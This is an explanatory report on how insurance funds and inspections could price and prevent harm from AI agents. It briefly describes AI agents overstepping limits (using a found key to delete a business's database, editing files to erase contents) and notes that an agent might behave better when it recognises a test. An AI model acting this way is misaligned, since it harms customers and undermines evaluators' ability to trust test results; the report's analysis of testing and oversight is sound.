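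Most employers get little inspection from their insurers. In a 2013 industry survey that Wurzelbacher and colleagues cite, insurers visited 13% of their large customers each year, and a typical visit lasted two hours. Insurers generally spend 1% to 3% of premiums on loss control, or $500 to $1,500 for an employer that pays $50,000 in premiums. But they can concentrate on their riskiest customers. One consultant whom Moore and colleagues interviewed visited a single site 28 times in a year.

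An inspection can also help the insurer without making anyone safer. If the consultant finds the factory dangerous and the insurer refuses to cover it, the insurer avoids the claims, but the workers still use the same saws. An insurer's falling claims are therefore weak evidence that its inspections prevent accidents.

### Ohio's visits and safety grants

Ohio's state insurer covers about two-thirds of the state's workers and has no private competitors. It doesn't need inspections to choose its customers, so its consultants mostly visit employers that ask for help, and it doesn't charge extra for the visits.

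Wurzelbacher and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurer, studied 4,606 employers that received visits between 2006 and 2017. They matched these employers with others of similar size, industry and claims history that had no visit. In the two years after the first visit, claim costs per worker fell 14% more among the visited employers. The total number of claims rose slightly, though this could be due to chance, and the number of claims for long absences hardly changed.

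Costs could have fallen because injuries became milder, or only because employers brought injured people back to work sooner. The small rise in claims does not necessarily mean that safety worsened, because a visit may encourage workers to report minor problems early.

The researchers also compared visited employers' costs before and after the visits. After four visits, costs were almost 50% lower than before the first. But employers that invite a consultant back three times probably care more about safety than most, and might have improved anyway. Employers also tended to request a visit after a few months of high claims, which would normally have fallen again anyway. The researchers left out the six months around the first visit to reduce this effect, but could not rule it out.

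Still, the visits in the matched comparison cost the insurer only about $1.2 million and saved an estimated $12.1 million on claims. A 2% cut in claim costs would have been enough to pay for them.

Ohio's insurer also helps pay for safety equipment, such as lifting tables for factories and hoists for moving patients. It contributed two to four dollars for each dollar from the employer, up to $40,000 per grant. Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls*, followed 468 employers that received grants from 2003 to 2009. Among the workers who used the new equipment, claims fell by 66% beyond the general decline over time, and claims for lost time fell by 78%.

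Those figures are probably too high. The study had no comparison group of employers without grants, and employers themselves reported which claims came from the affected workers. For most of the period, an employer also needed a recent claim that the equipment could have prevented. Many employers therefore qualified after a run of bad luck, when claims would tend to fall anyway. The researchers found little sign that bad luck or misreported claims had affected the results, but they advise employers to plan on the low end of the estimates.

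The grants also reached few people. At a typical large employer, 15% of the workforce used the new equipment. If those workers accounted for 15% of claims, a 66% drop among them would reduce the employer's total by only about 10%.

The researchers knew of no commercial insurer with a similar program. An employer can switch insurers each year, and its new insurer would then benefit from equipment the old one had paid for. A compulsory AI fund, like Ohio's insurer, would not have this problem. It could pay a start-up to add a confirmation step to its agent and benefit from fewer claims for as long as the start-up stayed in business.

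### Little evidence on private insurers

Outside Ohio, the most encouraging study of an insurer's visits comes from Minnesota. *Workers' compensation loss prevention representative contact and risk of lost-time injury* (Schofield, Alexander and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,360 small and medium-sized construction firms in a self-insured fund for six years. Firms that had one contact with the fund's safety staff had a 27% lower risk of a lost-time injury than firms that had none. The risk was 41% lower after two contacts and 28% lower after three or more.

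These contacts were not randomly assigned, and most were friendly services such as training, so firms that welcomed them may already have been better managed. The results also seem to depend on the method. *Risk factors for injuries in small and medium sized construction companies*, a University of Minnesota thesis on the same kind of firm, found no significant reduction for firms with three or more contacts. Schofield, the 2017 study's lead author, once worked in loss prevention for the insurer SFM, which published an interview with her about the research (SFM, 2017).

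Other studies reviewed by Wurzelbacher and colleagues are weaker. A California study compared two styles of visit with each other, but not with no visit at all. In another study, researchers asked Oregon employers whether they thought their insurer's advice had reduced losses. Of those that had used the advice, 73% said yes, but the researchers did not check injury records.

### Inspections assigned at random

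Random inspections by California's workplace safety agency provide a much better test. From 1996 to 2006, the agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26% more. The margins of error are wide (2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs), but both exclude zero.

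Because employers were selected at random, keen managers and recent accidents can't easily explain the difference. Levine (2012) told Congress that the study's team counted workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the team found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

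*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found a similar effect for randomly assigned federal inspections, which reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The paper estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

A trial in Ontario had a different result. Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,153 manufacturers with poor safety records to a government inspection, an offer of safety advice, or the usual services (*A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health*, 2012). Over the next 21 months, injuries followed the same trend in all three groups.

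Ontario's already frequent inspections may be part of the explanation. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *The effectiveness of targeted labour inspections in occupational health and safety*, Ontario made 15 inspections per 1,000 workers, against 0.5 in California. Inspectors visited 22% of the group meant to receive only the usual services and failed to visit 22% of the group assigned an inspection. If each inspection cut injuries by 9.4%, injuries in the two groups would therefore have differed by only about 5%, which the trial might have missed.

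The advice group is the most relevant to insurers, whose consultants also give advice and cannot fine anyone. Only 63% of the firms in that group took part, and the group as a whole did no better than the others. Non-randomized research in Washington State found that advisory visits had no clear effect at fixed workplaces such as factories, but reduced lost-time claims at construction firms more than enforcement did.

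Penalties may make inspections more effective. In Washington, claims at fixed workplaces fell 4.3% more after an inspection than at workplaces without one, but where the inspector issued a citation, the reduction was about 20%, excluding injuries such as strained backs. Cited workplaces probably had more to fix, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. A review described in ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, found strong evidence that actual penalties reduce injuries, but limited to mixed evidence that the threat of inspections and fines does. An AI fund that rarely inspected developers and relied on the threat of inspection to deter the rest might therefore achieve little.

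### German insurers can give orders

Germany's accident insurers have some of the powers of a government inspector. Book VII of the country's Social Code requires nearly all private employers to join the nonprofit insurer for their industry and generally bars injured workers from suing their employer. The insurers pay claims and write binding safety rules. Their inspectors can enter a workplace, order the employer to remove a hazard and, if the danger is immediate, make the order take effect at once. An employer that ignores an order risks a fine of up to €10,000.

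A German insurer can order a furniture factory to guard its saws, while a private American insurer can only raise the factory's premium or stop covering it. The German factory cannot escape the order by switching insurers. But it is hard to measure how many accidents these orders prevent. The German system covers almost everyone, so researchers have few uncovered employers to compare, and state inspectors visit many of the same workplaces.

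An AI fund would probably need similar powers. It couldn't punish a careless developer by canceling its membership, since that would leave the developer's victims without compensation.

### Do insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do much of what regulators do, because they study how accidents happen, set conditions and check whether customers meet them. In some industries, insurers have written safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Insurers have a strong motive to do this because they pay when the precautions fail.

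Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes prevent accidents, but argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this is much less common than supporters of the idea suggest. Competing insurers may cut prices to win customers and spend little on prevention. Research is also hard to keep from rivals. If one insurer spent $2 million on a test that predicts which agents delete databases, others could copy the test and charge less. The Ohio grants support this view, since a state monopoly paid for equipment that no known commercial insurer would fund.

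An insurer can also reduce what it pays without reducing harm, as Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the example of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). After a company is hacked, for example, lawyers may discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because customers who sue could obtain the report. That may save the insurer money, but the company loses a record that could help it prevent another attack.

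The framing shop's contract creates a similar problem because it limits the shop's recovery to $1,200 of its $40,000 loss. The developer's liability insurer therefore saves at most $1,200, plus legal costs, by preventing the deletion. It may save more by advising other developers to adopt the same contract. A no-fault fund that owed the shop $30,000 regardless of the contract would save far more by preventing the deletion, though it could also save money by rejecting valid claims.

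Trout also concludes that insurers' prevention efforts work best under no-fault rules, or under rules that make one party responsible for all the harm. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if governments required such insurance. He says the company did not fund the research.

### How much does an inspection have to achieve?

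Trout proposes a test that both camps could accept. Insurance improves safety overall only if the insurer's inspections, pricing and other efforts reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

In the earlier example, a developer without insurance that faced lawsuits chose a 4% chance of a $1,000 million accident. Suppose an insurer covers those lawsuits and recovers a share c of what it pays out by raising the developer's premiums. The developer then chooses a probability of 4%/c. If inspections cut that risk by a fraction r, and the developer keeps up its other precautions, insurance makes an accident less likely when:

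(4%/c) × (1 − r) < 4%, or r > 1 − c

Inspections therefore have to cut the risk by more than the share of the cost that the insurer absorbs. If the insurer recovers half of its payments, inspections have to cut the risk by more than half. California's inspections cut injuries by 9.4%, so equally effective inspections would be enough only if the insurer recovered more than about 91% of its payments. Inspections are less likely to achieve this if the developer takes less care because it expects the inspector to catch its mistakes.

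Inspections would offset only a small part of the risk added by a badly priced fund. With a flat levy, the developer in the example chose a 10% chance of an accident. Inspections that cut this risk by 9.4% would lower it to about 9.1%, still more than twice the 4% risk with lawsuits. They would have to cut it by 60% to match lawsuits. With the fund that charged half of each payment back to the developer, the risk was 3.75% before inspections, and the same 9.4% cut would lower it to 3.4%.

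Insurance does less to reduce a firm's care if the firm was already careless. A start-up that could never pay for a large accident may already spend nothing on preventing one, so insuring it can't make it much more careless, and even a modest inspection could help. Trout therefore sees the most potential for insurance to improve safety where the ordinary pressures to be careful are weakest, especially in catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product. He proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. He expects less benefit for routine harm to customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

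The framing shop's loss is one of those routine losses, but the shop can't easily compare developers' records before choosing one. Inspections might therefore do more to prevent such losses than Trout's general conclusion suggests, particularly if the fund published the results.

### What would an AI inspector examine?

A factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but an AI inspector would have to test the product and study how the developer runs it.

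| Area | What the inspector would do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Repeat the developer's safety tests and add new ones | The model before release, and the developer's own test results |
| Security | Try to break in, and check who can copy or alter the model | Internal systems and access records |
| Monitoring after release | Check whether the developer notices harmful behavior and acts on it | Samples of customer sessions, alerts and follow-up |
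| Incident response | Rehearse a serious failure and time the response | Engineers, emergency plans and records of past incidents |

The inspector could test for accidents like the one at PocketOS by building an imitation business with fake records, giving the agent a login that fails, and leaving a powerful digital key in an unrelated file. If the agent used the key to delete the records in 12 of 1,000 trials, the developer would have a specific problem to fix, and the inspector could repeat the test after the fix.

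A clean result would be less informative. If the agent deleted nothing in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 150 deletions a year if customers' agents met similar situations 50,000 times. An agent might also behave better if it recognized the test. The inspector would therefore have to compare the test results with real customers' sessions, which requires access to those sessions and protection for customers' privacy.

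To test incident response, the inspector could report an invented fault late on a Friday and measure how long the developer took to turn off its agent's ability to delete files for every customer. A developer that needed ten minutes would limit the damage from a real fault much better than one that needed three days. If customers ran the model on their own computers, the developer could not stop it at all, and the inspector would have to visit the businesses using it.

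Developers will hesitate to give outsiders this much access. An inspector who visits five competing companies learns trade secrets from all of them, and a stolen inspection report could help an attacker. The fund would need strict confidentiality rules, and inspectors might have to work partly on the developer's premises. Developers might also keep damaging findings out of writing for fear of lawsuits. They would have less to fear if a fund had replaced the right to sue, though they might still worry about higher charges from the fund.

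### What AI insurers do now

Few insurers inspect AI systems closely. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. An insurer that doesn't know it covers an agent has no reason to test one. Other insurers exclude AI, which also removes their reason to inspect it.

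Some newer policies cover AI explicitly. Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla tests a system before covering it, and the policy can pay if the system later performs worse than it did in that test.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers go further, with regular testing, deliberate attempts to make agents misbehave, help with fixing the problems, and a detailed technical report before settling a major claim. Requiring the technical report would counter the habit of keeping findings out of writing. Several of them work for Trout's company or other insurers, so they have a commercial interest in this advice. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, who include employees of a Japanese insurer, similarly argue that premiums tied to safety standards would encourage developers to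 be careful. Neither publication measures whether insured AI systems cause fewer accidents, and the market is probably too new for anyone to know.

Private insurers may also be inspecting the wrong companies. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The garden center's insurer could tell it to limit its chatbot to questions about plants, but it couldn't examine or change the underlying model. A fund that developers had to join could inspect the model once and reduce the risk for everyone who used it.

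A fund could also afford thorough inspections because there are so few large developers. If it collected $500 million a year and spent 2% of that on loss control, as insurers typically do, it would have $10 million for inspections, or $2 million for each of five developers. As in Ohio, the inspections would pay for themselves if they reduced claims by about 2%.

Timing would be harder. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. A year after an inspection, agents could be handling tasks eight times as long as those it covered. The fund would therefore have to inspect each major release and be able to order changes quickly. It would also need a fast appeals process, because wrongly ordering a developer to withdraw an agent for a month could cost the developer more than a year of claims would.

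## Could a fund price each AI developer's risk?

If an inspector finds a fault and the developer fixes it, the developer's charge should fall. Workers' compensation insurers adjust their prices based on past claims, and they can compare thousands of employers whose work changes slowly, but an AI fund might have five large members whose products change every few months.

### How many claims would the fund need?

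Actuaries often set credibility, the weight of a firm's own record in its premium, with the square-root rule, which starts from how much the number of claims varies by chance. If a firm can expect n independent claims, the actual number will fall within 1.645 × √n of that about nine times in ten. For this margin to be no more than 5% of n, n has to be at least (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082. A firm with that many claims gets full credibility, and a firm with fewer gets:

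Z = √(n / 1,082)

A developer with 10 expected claims therefore has a credibility of about 0.10. If it had 20 claims, twice the expected number, its premium would rise by only about 10%.

The table applies the rule to four kinds of harm, with invented numbers of claims for one large developer.

| Harm | Claims per year | Credibility after one year | Time to full credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders or refunds | 2,000 | 1.00 | 6.5 months |
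| Corrupted files | 600 | 0.74 | 22 months |
| Deleted databases | 30 | 0.17 | 36 years |
| A disaster once a decade | 0.1 | 0.01 | About 10,800 years |

These times are too short because the rule accounts for variation in the number of claims but not in their cost. If the standard deviation of a claim's cost is three times the average cost, the fund needs ten times as many claims to estimate the total cost as precisely as it would estimate the number of claims.

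The rule also assumes that claims are independent, but one software fault can harm thousands of customers. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models the total loss from an AI medical test as the loss from each error multiplied by the number of users. A fault in the test can affect everyone who takes it, while a doctor's mistake usually affects one patient. If 1,000 claims came from three faulty updates, the fund would have learned about only three mistakes, so it should give the developer's record much less than full weight.

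However, the square-root rule doesn't account for how much developers differ. Bühlmann credibility, another standard formula, does. If developers' true claim rates typically differ from the average by half, 10 claims get a weight of 0.71. If the rates typically differ by only a tenth, the weight is 0.09. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely even though the models were similarly capable, which suggests that developers' safeguards differ a lot. But five developers are too few to measure the typical difference well, so the fund would have to rely partly on judgment.

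The industry average would also be unreliable. If five developers had 10 claims each, the average would be based on 50 claims and have a margin of error of about 23%. A developer with 40% of the market would also account for much of that average. With a credibility of 0.10, it would pay 10% of the cost of an additional claim directly and 40% of the remaining 90% through the average, or 46% in total. That is close to the 47% charge-back that matched lawsuits in the earlier example. A developer with 2% of the market and the same credibility would pay only about 12%.

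### Sending the developer the bill

Low credibility protects small firms from bad luck, but the largest AI developers don't need this protection for ordinary claims. Ten payments of $30,000 come to $300,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. The fund could bill the developer for each payment, much as an insurer does under a policy with a large deductible. The developer would then bear the full cost of every claim the fund paid, and the fund wouldn't need to predict those claims in order to charge for them.

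A start-up with $400,000 in the bank couldn't safely pay this way, and even a large developer might not be able to pay for a disaster. The fund would therefore need predictions mainly for small developers and for rare, expensive harms, where there are the fewest claims.

Billing also works when models change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. A developer with 30 deletions a year would have only 20 before it replaced the model, too few to predict much about the next model. But it would still have a reason to test each model properly if it knew at release that the fund would bill it for every deletion.

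Some bills would arrive very late, however. When an agent fails, it often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results. For example, it might leave sales tax off some of the framing shop's invoices, and the shop might find out only when the state audits it three years later. The fund could still bill a large developer for a model it had retired, but a start-up might no longer exist. The fund could require start-ups to pay a deposit for late claims, though it would have to estimate how much.

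### Whose claim is it?

A fund's charges deter carelessness only if they fall on a company that could have prevented the harm. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes among model developers, data suppliers, companies that assemble the systems, and users over who caused a loss.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses definitions from the EU's AI Act to distinguish three roles. The deployer uses the system, the provider sells it under its own name, and the upstream provider supplies the part that failed or through which the harm occurred. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS would be the deployer, Cursor the provider and Anthropic probably the upstream provider. Railway, the cloud host, doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

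Even the facts of an incident can be hard to establish. The researchers had to work out each company's role from news articles because incident databases define "developer" and "deployer" differently. When the articles didn't identify a company, the researchers marked it as unknown. A fund could demand better evidence. Trout and colleagues warn that an insurer can't trace an error to its source without logs and details of the model's training.

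The fund could avoid many disputes by fixing each company's share of each claim in advance, perhaps 50% for the model's developer, 30% for the company that built the agent and 20% for the business that deployed it. But if the developer could prevent $150,000 of claims by spending $100,000 on a precaution, it would save only $75,000 and so wouldn't spend the money. Charging the developer the full amount would solve that problem, but it would remove the agent maker's incentive unless its contract with the developer passed some of the cost on to it.

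Criminals complicate pricing further. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) finds that malicious use is common among its incidents, and that most incidents harm people who never used the system. If a gang switched from one developer's voice generator to another's, claims against the second would jump even if its safeguards hadn't changed. But gangs may also choose the product with the weakest safeguards, so ignoring their crimes would undercharge a careless developer. The fund could charge only for scams that a reasonable check would have blocked, but it would then have to decide what was reasonable, much as a court does in a negligence case.

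### What the existing loss data cover

*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but that it isn't among the top 20 categories in insurance claims. Most insurers aren't set up to track AI losses and often record them under cyberattacks, product liability or claims against company directors. Allianz's *AI Risk* adds that AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove in many incidents.

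Lawsuits and news reports cover a different set of harms. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the businesses that deploy AI rarely appear. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds that businesses using other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk, according to *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026). Both findings could be right if those businesses absorb their losses without suing or telling a reporter, as the framing shop might. Copyright suits over training data also don't help estimate how often an agent deletes files.

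Even the number of lawsuits is unclear. Gallagher Re's report counts just over 700 American suits over generative AI from 2020 through 2025, while Trout and colleagues cite about 800 consumer suits in 2025 alone. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

Court records also leave out many failures. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an incident database with US federal court opinions. Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance make up about 15% of incidents, while roughly 5% of opinions cover similar topics. A fund that based its prices on court records would therefore charge too little for some of the harms it was created to cover.

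Public incident databases are broader but small, and they rarely record what an incident cost. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page features incident 1,697, in which a California police officer reportedly used a license plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. This is a serious abuse, but it is little help in estimating how often the product malfunctions.

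Old data can also mislead. The insurance company that employs Trout compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year and use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. If those figures are right, a fund that relied on the 2023 rate of incidents per unit of use would have overestimated the number of incidents in 2025 by a factor of five. But the company considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents have become more serious. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

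### A formula that doesn't wait for claims

Insurers usually estimate a customer's exposure to AI risk from its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that uses tests and usage records instead:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust for the system's design and the industry that uses it. "Accumulation" covers the chance that one fault causes many losses at once.

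Suppose a developer's agents encounter a failed login with a powerful key within reach 50,000 times a year. In tests, they use the key to delete data in 0.2% of these cases, and the fund pays $30,000 for each deletion. The expected cost is $3 million a year. The fund takes off 10% because the agents have limited permissions, then adds 20% because many customers are banks and 10% for accumulation. The fund adds no profit margin, so the developer owes about $3.6 million. If the developer then halves the failure rate, its charge drops to about $1.8 million at the next test, before the improvement could appear in claims records.

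Trout and colleagues designed most of their system for the many businesses that build on or use models, since insurers can spread risk across them. They suggest that insurers consider excluding losses caused by the underlying model's developer. A fund for five developers would have to price the risk of those losses. It could test models with so few developers, but it would need many more to estimate the adjustments for design, industry and accumulation.

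### Charging by use

Car insurers can charge by the mile, and an AI fund could charge by the number of actions an agent takes. Trout and colleagues propose that model developers and cloud hosts supply records of how often agents move money, run code or change outside systems. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that prices should depend on the customer, the task and the record of the agent's steps. The same deletion might cost nothing in a test folder and $40,000 in the framing shop's order database.

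This method measures how often something could go wrong, so it gives a developer a reason to limit dangerous permissions but little reason to make each action safer. A developer could also disguise dangerous actions. If the fund charged for deleting a file but not for editing one, an agent could edit the file to erase its contents. The fund would do better to charge for any action the customer couldn't reverse, and to compare the developer's records with the cloud host's.

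### Charging by test results

Safety tests are the most promising substitute for claims, because the fund can repeat them as often as it likes. But a small test isn't precise enough to set a price. If an agent deletes data in 2 of 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.7%, which puts the expected cost in the example between about $400,000 and $11 million. To meet the same standard as the square-root rule, the fund would need 1,082 failures, or about 540,000 trials. At 30 deletions a year, real customers would take more than 30 years to produce that many, but computers could run simulated trials much faster.

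A developer could cheat by training its model on the test questions. It could also run extra safeguards during the test and switch them off later to save money, or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

The fund could keep its tests secret, replace them often and buy access to the product as an ordinary customer. It could also compare the test results with later claims. If the tests predicted 100 deletions and customers reported 300, the fund could bill the developer for the other 200 and add a penalty. Cheating would then save the developer little money, unless the developer could also hide the claims. For rare disasters there would be no claims to compare, so the fund would depend much more on preventing cheating.

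### Charging by inspection grade

American property insurers use a schedule that scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, based on factors including its water supply and its firefighters' equipment and training. A household can pay less for insurance in a town with a better score even if no house there has burned down. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management.

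The discounts can be large. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Malpractice insurers gave anesthesiologists discounts of 15% to 25% for adopting safety practices developed from pooled claims. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate under anesthesia fell by about 90%, to roughly one patient in 100,000. Trout and colleagues report that many people consider the project that pooled the claims a major reason, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the project and how much from other medical improvements over those years.

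A developer could raise its grade by choosing the cheapest items on the schedule. Suppose a written emergency plan and a confirmation step each earn ten points, but the plan costs $50,000 and the step $5 million. The developer will write the plan first, even if the confirmation step would prevent far more harm. It could also rehearse for the inspection and neglect the plan afterward.

Unannounced visits would help stop developers from rehearsing for inspections. Weighting each item by the harm it prevents would help stop them from raising their scores with easy items that do little for safety. The fund would need evidence for those weights. Fire insurers can get theirs by comparing losses across thousands of towns, but with only five developers, the fund would have to run experiments, such as testing the same agent with and without a confirmation step.

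### Charging by near misses

Near misses provide more data than losses do. If an agent nearly deletes a database 540 times and actually deletes one 10 times, the near misses would have a credibility of 0.71 under the square-root rule, compared with 0.10 for the deletions. But even an accurate estimate of how often near misses happen may not be a good guide to losses.

A safer developer can have more near misses than a less safe one. Suppose two developers' agents each try to delete 600 databases by mistake. One developer's confirmation step stops 590 attempts, while the other's weaker check stops 300. The first has 590 near misses and 10 losses, and the second has 300 of each. If the fund charged for near misses, the safer developer would pay more. Charging both for all 600 attempts would be fairer to the safer developer but would ignore the value of its confirmation step.

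Developers could also avoid charges by not recording near misses, or by classifying an interrupted deletion as normal behavior. Trout and colleagues recommend a database of voluntary, anonymous reports, modeled on NASA's for aviation. A fund couldn't use anonymous reports to set an individual developer's charge, but it could use them to decide which failures to test for in every developer's product.

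### Asking experts, and paying them to be honest

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to price risks that may never produce useful claims data. The government would promise to cover certain disasters, and developers would have to pay a fee each time they trained a model above a set size. A government agency would estimate how much harm each disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed on its probability. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and the experts put its probability at 0.5%, the fee would be $50 million. If new safeguards led the experts to lower their estimate to 0.2%, the fee would fall to $20 million.

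The experts have little reason to work hard on their answers, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore pay respondents under a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year. Each expert answers yes or no, and also predicts how many of the others will say yes. On average they predict 20%, but 30% say yes. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

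yes: ln(0.30 / 0.20) = +0.41

no: ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13

At $1,000 a point, everyone who said yes gains $410 and everyone who said no loses $130. The full method also pays for accurate predictions.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own evidence as a clue to what others know. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result will suspect other experts have seen similar ones. She expects more people to say yes than the group will predict, so she expects to earn more by saying yes herself. An expert with reassuring evidence has the same reason to say no. This reasoning works only if each expert believes most of the others will answer honestly.

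A developer might still lie, since $410 is trivial next to a fee of $50 million. Trout suggests paying much more for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second option is cheaper, but it could tempt developers to exaggerate their rivals' risks. He would also fine developers that colluded and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. A developer could try to influence the independent experts instead, by funding their research or publishing only its reassuring test results before the survey.

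Advance polls would also undermine the method. If everyone already knew that 30% of experts would say yes, they would all predict 30%, and neither answer would earn anything. Trout would ban participants from polling experts just before the survey. But a university or newspaper could publish its own poll, and the government couldn't easily stop it.

The survey's questions matter as much as its scoring. Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear plants paid for government protection because the fees depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Yet his own sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the survey included only that question, two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same fee, however different their safeguards were. To reward care, the survey would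 need separate questions about each developer, and the experts would need to know each developer's safeguards.

The experts could also be honest but wrong. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found this was roughly right, while a government report's estimate of once in 20,000 years was not. The insurers stood to lose money if they set their premiums too low, but under the Bayesian Truth Serum, an expert's payment depends on what the other experts say, not on whether the disaster happens.

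## What would be lost if people harmed by AI could not sue?

Even a fund that priced every risk correctly would change only what a developer pays. A lawsuit can also force the developer to hand over internal documents, and it can end in a public ruling that other developers have to take into account. Employees gave up most of these advantages under workers' compensation, which made the fund their only remedy against the employer. An AI fund could also replace lawsuits, or it could pay victims and let them keep some or all of their right to sue.

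### What a court can do that a fund usually can't

People who could not sue would lose access to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge can punish a company that hides or destroys evidence. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driving software. Haykel notes that this was the first such verdict by an American jury in an Autopilot case. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data about the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. A no-fault fund would have had less reason to look for the data, because it could have paid the victims without deciding whether Tesla was careless.

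The same verdict shows how much punitive damages can add. The jury held Tesla responsible for about $43 million of the victims' losses and added $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. The total was nearly six times the compensation, which by Shavell's formula would be the right amount for a company that otherwise pays for only about 18% of the harm it is responsible for. But juries set punitive damages to punish conduct they find outrageous, not by this formula, so the total may be far too high or too low to deter harm properly.

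Many states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so a company has to pay them itself even if it is otherwise fully insured. But punitive damages are hard to win. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes a 2020 Missouri law that requires "clear and convincing" evidence for them, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. Utah takes half of any punitive damages above $50,000, so victims have less reason to ask for them, although the company still pays the full amount.

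Damages for pain and suffering matter most when the victim has no income. If a fund covered only bills and lost wages, it might pay for little more than the funeral of a 14-year-old. Even if the developer had to reimburse the fund in full, it would have almost no financial reason to prevent such deaths. A fund can avoid this problem by paying a set amount for each death, as the federal vaccine program does ($250,000), and it can also charge the developer more than the family receives, as Arlen proposes.

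Finally, courts make public rulings. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, and treated the company's app as a product for part of her case. Lawyers for other chatbot companies could use that decision to advise their clients. They would learn much less from a fund's payment about what courts expect of a careful developer.

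Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see two further advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge each accident on its facts when the technology has outpaced the regulator's rules. An industry may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. A fund that depended on five large developers for money and information could be especially easy to influence.

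### Few victims get that far

Most people who could sue never do. Nora Freeman Engstrom reports in a 2015 review for the online law journal Jotwell that only about 2% of patients injured by medical negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims receives no payment. On those figures, fewer than 2 in 100 negligently injured patients get money from a lawsuit.

Cases that reach court can take years or decades, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment. A settlement usually ends discovery and leaves no precedent. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, complain that most cases end in agreements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations into what went wrong. Many settlements also require both sides to keep the terms confidential.

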